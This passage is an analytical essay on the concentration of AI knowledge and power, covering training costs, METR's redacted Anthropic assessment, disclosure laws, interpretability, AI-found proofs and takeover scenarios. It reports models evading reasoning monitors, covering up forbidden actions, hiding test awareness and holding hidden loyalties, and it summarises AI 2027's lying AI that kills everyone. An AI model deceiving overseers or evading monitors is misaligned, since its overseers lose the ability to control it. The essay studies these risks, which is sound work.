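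The main reason is cost. The Index's 2025 edition put the cost of training at about $79 million for GPT-4 and about $170 million for Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in July 2024. Epoch AI estimates such figures from the number of chips a company used, how long it used them, and what it would have cost to rent them. The figures leave out salaries and failed experiments. Epoch AI's researchers found in 2024 that the cost of the most expensive training runs had grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year since 2016. At that rate, the cost would rise from $100 million to about $1.4 billion in three years.

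Academics who can't afford to work with large models can still study small ones. But *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) argues that they may be unable to reproduce or challenge companies' claims about the large ones. Here a lack of access causes a lack of understanding. Physicists without a particle accelerator are in a similar position, except that accelerator operators usually publish their results and don't sell them.

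Many academics have also moved to industry. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson reported in *Science* in 2023 that the share of new AI PhDs in the United States going into industry rose from 21 per cent in 2004 to almost 70 per cent in 2020, and that companies were hiring AI professors at about eight times the 2006 rate. Hardwig noted that laypeople have to judge experts largely by their motives. That is harder when most of the people qualified to comment work, or hope to work, for a company with something to sell.

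### A couple of hundred people

People sometimes claim that only a few hundred people can train a frontier model. An opinion column in The Blaze, *Just hundreds of people control earth's future. What do they want?*, quotes one of them, the entrepreneur Naveen Rao, as saying that perhaps "only a couple hundred people in the world" have the necessary expertise. Rao co-founded MosaicML, which helped other companies train their own models, so he knew the work well and made money from its difficulty.

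The column cites no count to support the number, and one may not exist. Reuters reported in May 2025 that estimates of the elite group ranged from a few dozen people to about a thousand. In 2017 the Canadian company Element AI guessed that fewer than 10,000 people could do serious AI research of any kind. The people making these estimates evidently meant different things by expertise, so "a few hundred" is best treated as one experienced man's estimate.

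Author lists suggest a larger number. OpenAI credited about 280 people in its GPT-4 report, and Google's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 names more than 3,000. Many of them probably did something fairly peripheral, as on the 99-author physics paper that Hardwig discussed. Others are experts in one part of the job, such as cleaning data or keeping thousands of chips working together, and could not do the rest. Understanding of how to build a frontier model is therefore mostly scattered across people within a company, like knowledge of how to make a pencil. It is still concentrated within society as a whole, because those people all work in a few buildings.

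Rao may still be roughly right about a narrower group, the people who know what to do when an expensive training run goes wrong. In 2022 Meta gave outsiders a rare view of this work by publishing the logbook for OPT-175B, a model the size of GPT-3. Over about two months, Meta's engineers restarted the run by hand at least 35 times because chips had failed or the model's errors had suddenly shot up. They tried one remedy after another, often without knowing which would work. Much of what they learned was tacit, like the laser builders' knowledge of where to put the capacitor, so they would be much more useful on the next run than somebody who had only read the finished paper.

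Such knowledge moves when people do. According to The Blaze's column, 11 of the 14 authors of Meta's first Llama paper had left the company by 2025, and many of them resurfaced at Mistral, a new company in Paris. The column also describes how DeepSeek, a laboratory in Hangzhou, matched the best American systems in early 2025 with about a tenth of the computing power. A monopoly of knowledge in Innis's sense would have been harder to break. (The column isn't a very careful source. It gets the first name of one of the transformer's inventors wrong.)

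Companies are now trying harder to keep their knowledge secret. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has built highly restricted computing clusters and plans to move more of its research into similar ones to protect its algorithmic secrets. This should make theft harder, but researchers who change jobs will still remember what they learned.

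### What METR saw at Anthropic

By 2026 outsiders could not easily tell even how fast the leading AI companies were progressing, because the companies' best models were unreleased. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, got an unusually close look at Anthropic. The company gave METR internal data over about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. METR wanted to find out whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any acceleration came from using AI to do the research.

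METR's researchers saw test scores for unreleased models and measures of how efficiently Anthropic trained them. They also saw figures for computing power, code and spending on AI agents, staff surveys, and documents about research AI had done by itself. They held about 15 interviews, which excluded some particularly sensitive topics. Anthropic refused a few of their requests for data.

The estimate that attracted the most attention used an index that combines a model's scores on many tests into one number. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had climbed this index about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. In twelve months, the company had made as much progress as would previously have taken it between 18 and 34 months. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between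 March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

METR thought AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it. Staff said that AI mainly helped human researchers and did little entirely by itself, though METR saw some signs that this would change soon. METR found no bottleneck that would clearly stop further progress within a year, but it wasn't confident about this because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more.

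The surveys are the weakest part of the public evidence. The Indian Express reports in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that people using Anthropic's best internal model said AI made them about 12 times as productive, on average. Yet progress only doubled. They may have overestimated, or AI may have helped most with tasks that weren't holding the research back. In May, METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic's February risk report partly because it relied on a staff survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions. In November, METR again warned that such answers were hard to interpret.

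The public version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers can't weigh that evidence. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public. METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, which they did.

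Anthropic told METR that it had removed confidential details that might help competitors move faster. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, he wrote that explaining exactly what was speeding up Anthropic's AI development would be commercially sensitive and might give rivals "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR.

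Both reasons are plausible, and outsiders can't tell how much each one mattered. If a technique had doubled the pace of research at Anthropic, a full description might well double it elsewhere. But the company was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and it chose for itself which passages to remove. Someone who suspected that it had removed an embarrassing fact along with the dangerous ones would have no way to check.

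METR told readers that they had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal", which puts them in the position of Hardwig's layperson. There are some good reasons to trust METR. It is funded by donations and doesn't accept payment for its assessments, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models. It also disclosed that its own staff disagreed. But METR depends on companies for access, and a company that disliked one assessment could refuse the next.

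An earlier episode shows why even a partly redacted assessment is useful. Anthropic stated in a report published in August that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. METR could read the private version, which gave a central estimate just below two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). The private version described this estimate as more likely too high than too low, but added that a factor above two seemed plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97. The public statement was technically accurate, but METR thought "roughly two" would have told readers more.

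The unreleased models also affect the main estimate. The blogger thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once and then continued at its old pace. Including the internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9 and made that argument hard to defend. The Canadian laser is a fair comparison on this question, since a few people had the best evidence and kept most of it secret, though they were quite uncertain about what it meant.

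In September Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused the industry of "gambling with our lives". Two researchers, Sharma and Monalisa, argued in The Indian Express that the public should not have to depend on employees speaking out to learn that something may be going seriously wrong.

### What the law makes companies disclose

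California's main law on the subject, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It covers companies that train a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and state how involved outside evaluators were.

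Some of the information goes only to the state. Companies must tell California's emergency office about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The larger ones must also send it regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use only internally. A company may redact trade secrets from what it publishes, but it must describe and justify the redactions as far as it safely can and keep the full text for five years. A separate California law requires developers to post a general summary of their training data.

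New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, largely follows California's law, but it shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours and sets up an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required anyone who puts a new general-purpose model on the European market to publish a summary of the content used to train it. Developers must also keep technical documents on the model's design, its training process and the computing power used, and give them to the EU's AI Office on request. Makers of the largest models have to assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies that break these rules.

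A European official can demand to see much of what OpenAI left out of the GPT-4 report, while a European voter sees only the summary. That may be a sensible compromise, because publishing the technical documents would help competitors more than voters. But it works only if some officials can understand the documents, and governments have to recruit those people from the same small pool as the companies, usually for much lower pay.

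None of these laws would make a company publish the kind of evidence that Anthropic redacted. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has since proposed a law that would put independent evaluators inside AI companies with much the same access as employees.

### Why the builders don't fully understand their models

If Anthropic published everything it knew, people would learn how to make a model like Claude, but they still wouldn't understand how it works the way an engineer understands how a lift works.

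A language model is a long calculation with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Before training, the parameters are random, and so is the output. The training program feeds the model a stretch of text and has it assign a probability to every possible next word or fragment of a word. The program compares these probabilities with what actually came next, calculates which direction to move each parameter to reduce the error, and adjusts them all slightly. After repeating this across trillions of words, the program has produced a model that can write a sonnet or find a fault in software.

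Engineers choose the structure of a model's calculation, the training text and the rule for adjusting the parameters. Training then sets the parameters' values, and nobody assigns any parameter a function. By contrast, a lift's designer includes a brake to stop the lift and records that purpose in a drawing. No such drawing exists for a model because nobody needed one to build it.

The builders' ignorance seems strange because they can look at every parameter. Samuel could read all 16 weights in his draughts program, but GPT-3 has 175 billion. Reading one per second without a break would take about 5,500 years, and the reader would finish with a list of numbers whose effects depend on all the others.

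Amodei has called this lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". He is probably exaggerating, since doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain. But what they didn't understand was the human body, whereas AI developers don't understand systems they built themselves. New AI models also sometimes have abilities their developers did not expect.

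Interpretability, research that tries to explain what happens inside an AI model, has had some successes. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues examined a very small network that had learned to add numbers on a clock face with 113 hours. The network turned each number into an angle and combined the angles with trigonometry. The researchers could describe this method almost completely, but the network did only this one task.

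Larger models are much harder to understand. In 2025 a team at Anthropic traced how one of the company's smaller Claude models adds 36 and 59. One part estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out that it must end in 5, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, its answer described carrying the one, as schools teach, which was not the method it had used. The team wrote that its methods gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts it tried.

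### From full explanation to monitoring

On 3 December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it had changed its priorities. It had mainly aimed to break models into components that people could understand, and to describe how those components together produce a model's behaviour. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team would now focus on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account had proved difficult, but the team was making better progress at translating a model's internal activity into words.

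Lindsey also explained why the team was in a hurry. Companies have monitored their models largely by reading the reasoning the models write out before answering. That works less well as models learn to solve problems without writing the steps down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Models had also misbehaved in ways that needed investigating, including attacks on real people's computer systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions.

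*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) introduced one of the new tools, the natural language autoencoder. A running model's internal state at any moment is a long list of numbers. The researchers train one copy of the model to describe that state in ordinary English and a second copy to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards both copies more for closer reconstructions. A description that lets the second copy rebuild the state must contain a good deal of information about it.

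The researchers used the method on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Other techniques supported the finding, which was useful because a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual.

Even so, the training rewards only accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly require the English to be true or even readable. Two copies of a model could in principle pass information through odd wording that a human reader would misunderstand. People who rely on these descriptions are also trusting one model's description of another, so Anthropic's experts depend on the models somewhat as laypeople depend on the experts. The company already uses monitors based on these tools in its products, but the interpretability team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

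Google DeepMind's interpretability team had reached a similar decision a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Smith and seven colleagues, described a move from ambitious reverse-engineering to practical problems on which the team could measure its progress. Two of the strongest groups in the field independently lowered their ambitions, which suggests that a full explanation of a frontier model isn't close but doesn't show that one is impossible.

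Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the company Goodfire, thinks the field gave up too easily. Researchers had found neurons (the small units that make up a network) that seemed to respond to several unrelated things. A famous one in an image model responded to cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was that networks have too few neurons and so use the same ones for unrelated ideas, which researchers must separate before they can study anything else.

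Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that neurons in that early model were hard to interpret because its design had faults and the tools for examining it were weak. In models with ordinary later improvements, he found 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret, compared with almost none before. He thinks people can now understand most neurons even in models with trillions of parameters.

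He calls this a working hypothesis. If it holds up, it would be very good news, but people would still understand only most of the parts of frontier models and not yet the whole, where now nobody understands even the parts. Bank risk managers had reached the same stage before 2008. A model's behaviour comes from enormous numbers of neurons acting together, so knowing what each one responds to isn't enough to predict what the model will do when a stranger asks it to break into a hospital's computers.

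No one currently understands a frontier model as a whole, including the people who made it. Its makers still own it and can switch it off. Monitoring might let them keep control without understanding the model, just as a smoke alarm can protect a family who know nothing about combustion, as long as the alarm goes off when it should.

### Who reads the code

The software around the models used to be easier to understand than the models themselves, because people wrote it. AI now writes most of the production code at Google DeepMind, but Decrypt reported in October 2026 that about 88 per cent of code changes there still needed a human to steer or contribute. The company said it had seen no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. A person can steer a change without reading every line, so the 88 per cent figure is better evidence of human control than of human understanding.

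At Anthropic, contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. If that means eight times as much per person, someone who once spent an hour a day reading new code carefully would now need a full working day. Presumably most people instead run tests, ask another model to review the code and read the parts that worry them. A program can now be incomprehensible from the start, whereas Weizenbaum thought that programs became incomprehensible because their authors left.

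Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated how much more research an eightfold increase in code represented. The increase in research would be smaller, because researchers also have to think of experiments and interpret the results. He calculated that AI coding tools had at least doubled what a researcher could get done, assuming each line of code was as good and as concise as before. Others at METR disagreed with his assumptions. He also noted that Claude had checked his mathematics but no second human had.

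### Checking a proof and understanding it

Mathematics is the one field where people can be almost certain that a machine is right without following its reasoning. A proof checker is a fairly simple program that reads a proof in a formal language and checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Someone still has to make sure that the formal statement matches what mathematicians meant. After that, nobody needs to trust whoever wrote the proof, so Hardwig's layperson has a way to check an expert he can't understand.

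On 2 December 2026 Anthropic posted a five-page paper that settled the invariant subspace problem. An operator is a rule that moves the points of a space around, as a matrix does. In a complex space with finitely many dimensions, and at least two, every operator keeps the points of some line through the origin on that line. Mathematicians had wondered for decades whether something similar must hold in a Hilbert space, the standard infinite-dimensional version. They asked whether every well-behaved (bounded) operator maps some smaller closed space, other than the single point zero, into itself. The paper shows that the answer is no by constructing an operator that maps no such space into itself.

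*Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), a post on the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, reports that an internal model found the argument for a counterexample, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed proof checkers. The checkers established that the counterexample works, but mathematicians also want to know why it works and whether the same method would settle other questions. The paper is only five pages long, so specialists can find out. At first only a few experts understood the whole argument, but because the paper is public, many more can learn it without Anthropic's permission. Outsiders can't use the model that found it, however.

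A proof can also be too long for a person to follow line by line. In November, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. thezvi, in *AI #196*, reports that Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the formal proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. At a thousand lines each working day, the longer version would take about seventy years to read and the shorter one about four months. Experts may well grasp the main ideas without reading either, but it is hard to believe that any human had followed every line of the original, although a computer had checked them all.

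In November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a paper on minimum spanning trees that showed another way for people to take part. The problem is to find the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network. The Czech mathematician Otakar Borůvka solved a version of it in 1926 while working out how to bring electricity to southern Moravia. The new paper gives a method that uses no random choices and runs in time proportional to the size of the network. Computer scientists had been looking for such a method for decades.

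According to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), the authors wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", in this case OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. They had verified, simplified and clarified the ideas. That takes understanding, since nobody can safely remove a step from an argument without knowing its purpose. Here too a few experts understand the whole method, and their work makes it easier for others to understand it, but the experts came to understand it after a machine had found it.

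In 2002, before any AI was involved in this problem, Seth Pettie and Vijaya Ramachandran published a method for finding minimum spanning trees and proved that no method without random choices could be faster by more than a constant factor. They understood every step of it, but nobody knew how fast it was. The new result means that its running time was always proportional to the size of the network.

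## How superior knowledge could become control, 2024 to 2026

The people who build frontier models don't fully understand them, but they know more than anyone else about what the unreleased ones can do. Since 2024 several writers have tried to work out how a small group could turn such a lead into control over everyone else. In nearly all of their accounts, the group needs something besides knowledge, such as command of an army or ownership of the machines.

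### A few hundred people in San Francisco

Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI employee, wrote in *Situational Awareness* that "perhaps a few hundred people", most of them in San Francisco and the AI laboratories, could see what was about to happen, and he counted himself among them. He wrote that others had derided these people as crazy, but that they had trusted the trend lines and so had correctly predicted the advances of the past few years.

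The number resembles Naveen Rao's "couple hundred", but Rao meant people who could train a frontier model. Aschenbrenner meant people who took seriously the idea that AI might match human abilities by about 2027 and far exceed them soon afterwards. That group could include people who had never trained a model, though many who could train one did not expect such rapid progress. Aschenbrenner gave no basis for his figure and admitted that nobody yet knew whether the group would be right about the next few years.

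People who see a change coming can prepare for it before others do, but Aschenbrenner did not argue that the few hundred would end up ruling. He thought no start-up could handle superintelligence and expected the American government to have some kind of AI project of its own by 2027 or 2028. He wrote that his friends might go down in history like Leo Szilard, Oppenheimer and Teller. Szilard drafted a petition that never reached Truman, and Oppenheimer lost his security clearance in 1954. If the comparison holds, the people who best foresee the change will have a great deal of influence at first and much less once the state gets involved.

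### Soldiers who could refuse

In August 1991 a group of Soviet officials detained President Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. An elite KGB unit refused to storm the parliament building where the plotters' opponents had gathered, and the coup collapsed within three days of starting. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove the need for such people's cooperation. Even dictators now depend on soldiers, officials and workers. If machines could do all those jobs, a ruler could replace the people with systems that obeyed only him.

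The argument assumes AI that surpasses the best human experts at things like strategy and weapons design, and robots that can do a soldier's job. It also assumes that armies or governments use these systems, and that the systems place a leader's orders above the law. This last assumption sounds like the hardest to satisfy in a democracy, but the paper describes how it might happen without anyone planning a coup. During a stand-off with a rival, an army buys robots in a hurry. The developers train them to obey both the law and the head of state, and nobody settles what they should do when the two conflict. Later, the head of state gives an illegal order, and the robots carry it out.

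He might not need many of them. In the past a few battalions have been enough for a successful coup if the rest of the army stayed out of it. Strikes would achieve little afterwards, because machines could do the strikers' work. The new ruler could also get rid of the allies who had helped him. Veblen thought engineers could stop industry by walking out together, but in this case the people with the strongest reason to walk out would no longer be running anything.

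The ruler in this account can know as little about AI as Truman knew about bomb design. His advantage comes from his office and from the fact that no one can refuse him.

The plan could fail at several points. Armies tend to be careful with new weapons, and a legislature could decide in advance which orders the machines must reject. A president might also want such a rule, since he will one day hand the same machines to a successor. But Davidson and colleagues point out that a good rule is difficult to write. In a constitutional crisis, the courts and the president may disagree about what is legal, and a machine may lack the information to judge. Ten thousand copies of one system might all make the same choice at once, whereas ten thousand human soldiers facing the same problem would probably not all resolve it the same way, and their hesitation would give everyone else time.

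The plotter must also trust his AI systems. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups*, the version of the report on the Alignment Forum, noted that the plotter could not easily use people to monitor them, because most people would oppose what he was doing. If the systems had goals of their own, he would have given them an excellent chance to take power. That risk ought to deter a sensible plotter, but a reckless one might go ahead anyway, which would leave everyone worse off, including him.

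### Loyalties that nobody can see

Davidson and colleagues also consider AI with a hidden loyalty, which would appear to serve the institution using it while working for somebody else. They think an executive at a leading AI company is most likely to arrange this, though a government official or a foreign power might try. AI systems increasingly help to build their successors, so one disloyal generation might pass its loyalty on to the next. An army might eventually buy a later system without knowing whom it served.

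This route to a coup depends more on concentration of understanding than any other in the report, because it works only if somebody knows a fact about the system that no inspector discovers. Hardwig advised laypeople who can't follow an expert's argument to look at the expert's motives, but that doesn't help when the motive is hidden and belongs to a machine that can pass the usual tests.

The April 2025 paper argued that nobody could easily train deception into a prominent model in secret. The deception that researchers had managed to train into models was basic and easy to find, and the technical work would have involved so many people that somebody would probably have noticed. A large human staff offers less protection as AI takes over more of the research, because a chief executive who can give the job to AI doesn't have to tell any engineer about it.

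Inspectors will have better tools as well. They can test a system in a wide range of situations, study its internal activity, and examine its training data. The paper does not claim that hiding a loyalty will always be easier than finding one. It warns that inspectors may have weaker AI than the company they are inspecting, or that the company may refuse them access to the parts they most need to see. Anthropic's limits on what METR could see make the second concern reasonable, although METR was measuring the pace of research and nobody suspected a hidden loyalty.

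### A few people with the best machines

A small group with sole use of the most capable AI might not need an army of robots. Davidson and colleagues expect the largest AI company to have computers capable of about 10^23 operations a second by 2030. Estimates of the computing done by a human brain run from 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second. If AI used computing power as efficiently as a brain does, the company could therefore run, very roughly, between a million and ten billion AI workers. A system that thought ten times as fast as a person and never stopped would do in one day what takes a person 30 eight-hour days.

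Many employees of the leading AI companies can now use their company's strongest models some months before the public gets a more restricted version. The paper predicts that access will narrow, because companies will keep the most dangerous abilities away from most of their own staff, and because human researchers will no longer need the models for their work once AI can do AI research. That could leave a few executives or senior officials directing the whole AI workforce. They might use it to design weapons or break into military systems. They might also use it in ordinary politics, to write propaganda and find weak points in a constitution, so that an elected leader could remove the checks on his power one at a time.

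Exclusive access requires rivals to stay behind, and the paper's own figures give some reason to doubt that they will. Rising training costs force competitors to give up on building the best model, but the computing power needed to match a given level of ability has been falling by about two-thirds a year. At that rate, somebody could match a $100 million model two years later for about $11 million. The number of groups training very expensive models has also grown, from four before 2020 to more than twenty since.

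Davidson and colleagues think these trends are weaker than the ones pushing towards concentration, mainly because of what might happen when AI fully automates AI research. Davidson estimates a 40 per cent chance that software improvements alone would bring three years' worth of progress in the four months after that. A competitor four months behind would then be as far behind as GPT-2 was behind ChatGPT, whereas at the old pace of progress it would have a slightly worse product.

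Three years of progress in four months is nine times the normal rate. METR estimated that Anthropic's rate in October 2026 was about twice normal, with people still doing much of the research. This is a real acceleration, but it doesn't show that a jump to nine times will follow.

### Why a small lead might grow

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse expect AI to compress a century of technological progress into a decade or less. The world's total research effort now grows by less than 5 per cent a year, but they calculate that AI's cognitive work is growing more than 500 times as fast as that of humans. Once AI and humans do about the same amount of this work, the total will start to grow at closer to AI's rate. They argue that a group with a small head start in such a period could get proportionally further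 and further ahead, even if everyone was following the same path.

Ordinary exponential growth doesn't have this effect. If two economies both grow by 10 per cent a year and one starts at twice the size of the other, the absolute gap between them widens, but the larger will still be twice the size of the smaller in fifty years.

The ratio changes if being larger also raises an economy's percentage growth rate. A simple equation for this is dx/dt = x², where x is size and t is time. An actor of size 1 initially grows at 100 per cent per unit of time, and an actor of size 2 at 200 per cent. The solution is x(t) = a/(1 − at), where a is the starting size.

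| Time | Leader | Follower | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 to 1 |
| 0.2 | 3.33 | 1.25 | 2.7 to 1 |
| 0.4 | 10 | 1.67 | 6 to 1 |
| 0.45 | 20 | 1.82 | 11 to 1 |

MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate the point with a different curve, e^(t²), and put the leader one unit of time ahead of the follower. The leader is about 20 times as large as the follower at time 1 and about 150 times as large at time 2.

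These calculations leave out copying, trade and physical limits, and each omission matters. The leader in the table would become infinitely large at time 0.5, which is impossible, so the equation must stop being true before then. If growth stops at a size of 10 because no more chips or power stations are available, the leader reaches that size at time 0.4 and the follower at time 0.9, after which they are equal again.

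Copying at a fixed delay narrows the gap but does not stop it from growing. Suppose the follower can always match what the leader had 0.1 units of time earlier. At time 0.4 it then has 5 instead of 1.67, which brings the ratio back to two to one. But the leader is accelerating, so the same delay soon leaves the follower further behind. The ratio is three to one at time 0.45 and eleven to one at 0.49. The follower has to keep shortening the delay to hold the ratio steady. Trade might help it more, because the leader could gain by selling the follower some of its output, much as Hanson argued against Yudkowsky.

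So even on generous assumptions, the leader may have only a limited time before others catch up, and much depends on whether it can secure a permanent advantage in that time. In the extreme case, its lead would amount to what Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage. MacAskill and Moorhouse also suggest quieter methods that a leading company or country might use, such as buying up rare minerals and the best sites for power stations, covering stretches of the open sea with solar farms, filing patents on an enormous scale, or lobbying for favourable regulations. These methods mostly depend on property and law. A mining concession is worth having only while a government will enforce it, so others could still resist unless the leader also had the force to overrule them.

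Nobody knows whether growth would stay faster than exponential for long enough to matter. METR found that one company's progress had sped up. This could reflect a curve like the one in the table or a single jump to a faster, steady pace.

### The committee in *AI 2027*

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how all this might unfold. They chose this form because writing out the whole picture forces an author to notice connections, and specific predictions let readers check later who was right. *AI 2027* follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain, whose AI takes over most of the company's research. The researchers then discover that the AI has been lying to them about work that could have exposed its real goals.

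The company's leaders and some senior defence officials have to decide whether to slow down. The evidence is alarming but inconclusive, China is a few months behind, and they stand to lose a lot of power if they slow down. In one ending they carry on, and the AI eventually kills everyone. In the other they slow down, combine the leading American projects, bring in outside researchers and build a superintelligence that does what they want.

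"They" are a committee of OpenBrain executives and government officials. The superintelligence serves the committee and gives it extremely good advice, which puts the committee in a position to decide humanity's future. The committee happens to decide fairly well. It releases the AI to the public, the economy booms, and people begin to settle space. In this scenario, solving the technical problem of controlling the AI creates the ruling elite. Yudkowsky had faced the same difficulty in 2004 and tried to avoid it by having the programmers hand the decision to humanity as a whole.

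The committee members need the superintelligence to obey them, and they need to have it before anyone else does. They don't have to understand it any better than Forster's characters understood the Machine. The public finds out late because it sees only models that are months old, and at that stage a few months make a huge difference.

The blogger Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, wrote in *Introducing AI 2027* that if people succeed in aligning AI, power will likely pass by default to between ten and a hundred technology magnates and officials. He thought this group would be too divided to be a crushing dictatorship, though one could fairly call the arrangement "technofeudalism".

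Division among the rulers is a check on their power, but it may not last. According to the scenario's summary, new rulers with fully loyal machines could ignore even their former allies. Committee members who no longer need one another also have less reason to compromise. The team later guessed the chance that a chief executive would use AI to become a dictator, assuming AI did not take over by itself. Their answers ranged from 2 to 20 per cent, which suggests there is little evidence to base such a number on.

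### Governments that no longer need taxpayers

In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that ordinary people could lose their power without anyone staging a coup. They say governments and companies look after people because people produce wealth and can make trouble by voting or revolting. A government that lives on income tax has good reason to build schools, because educated people earn more and pay more tax. If AI does nearly all the work more cheaply than people can, revenue will come from a few AI companies and their customers, and spending on schools will no longer bring in more tax.

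Drago and Laine base their argument on the resource curse, the tendency of countries with plenty of oil or minerals to end up poorer and worse governed than expected. Rulers of these countries can sell the oil without much help from the population, so they have little reason to invest in their people. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect, because oil wells eventually run dry and still need some workers. They also answer the common objection that people will always prefer human teachers, arguing that parents may well prefer them but that this doesn't give anybody an incentive to pay for the school.

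The curse has exceptions, which Drago and Laine discuss. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compared Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries earned a little over $8,000 per head from natural resources in the two decades to 2014, and each had had the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman the death rate among young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. Infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea, where the president's circle kept most of the money, was still 109 per thousand in 2010. Norway did better than either country, and its oil fund now holds more than $300,000 for each citizen.

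Eibl and Hertog think rulers like Oman's spent money on welfare because they feared revolt. Drago and Laine doubt the threat of revolt would work against a government with AI surveillance and armed drones. They regard Norway's route as more promising. Norway was already a stable democracy with honest officials when it found oil, though few countries are in that position.

The Norwegian case also exposes a gap in the argument. Voters who produce nothing can still remove a government, as pensioners do regularly. For the curse to take hold in a working democracy, the AI companies' money must also buy enough influence to make the vote ineffective, or somebody must abolish the vote. Either could happen. Drago and Laine offer a useful early sign, the share of government revenue that comes from corporate taxes. In 2022 that share averaged 11.5 per cent in rich countries, whereas oil supplies about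 30 per cent of Norway's revenue and 75 per cent of Saudi Arabia's. If AI pushed the corporate share towards those levels, their account would look much stronger.

Superior knowledge plays almost no part in this. The Sultan of Oman, for example, didn't need to know petroleum geology. Kaczynski had described an elite that no longer needed the masses' labour, and Drago and Laine give an economic reason why even a fairly ordinary government might drift in that direction.

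### Losing influence with nobody in charge

Jan Kulveit and five colleagues argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that humanity might lose its influence without any group gaining it, whereas all the accounts so far end with a group of people in control. Economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they need people to run. A company that treats its customers and workers badly enough loses them. As AI takes over the work, the decisions and eventually much of the buying and selling, the pressure to treat people well weakens.

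No single step looks like a surrender of control. A firm lets AI choose its suppliers because its competitors do. Officials let AI draft regulations because there are too many to write by hand, and the drafts favour the kind of growth that AI-run firms produce. People get more of their news and advice from AI, which affects what they ask of officials. Each change makes the next one easier, and anyone who holds out falls behind. Even shareholders may lose control, since owners who insist on making decisions themselves will be outcompeted. This is close to Winner's view that experts mostly serve the needs of the systems they have inherited, and in both cases there may be no one to overthrow. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) puts such losses among the risks that don't require any particular AI system to behave badly.

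People can delegate many decisions without becoming permanently disempowered. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that people who delegate may keep the right to decide, other ways of getting the work done, and institutions that can change the arrangement. Airline passengers, for example, delegate everything to the crew for a few hours and are no worse off. Permanent disempowerment would require people to lose every realistic way of taking the decisions back, and one can look for that loss. A hospital that has delegated its records to a computer isn't helpless if it could still run on paper for a week.

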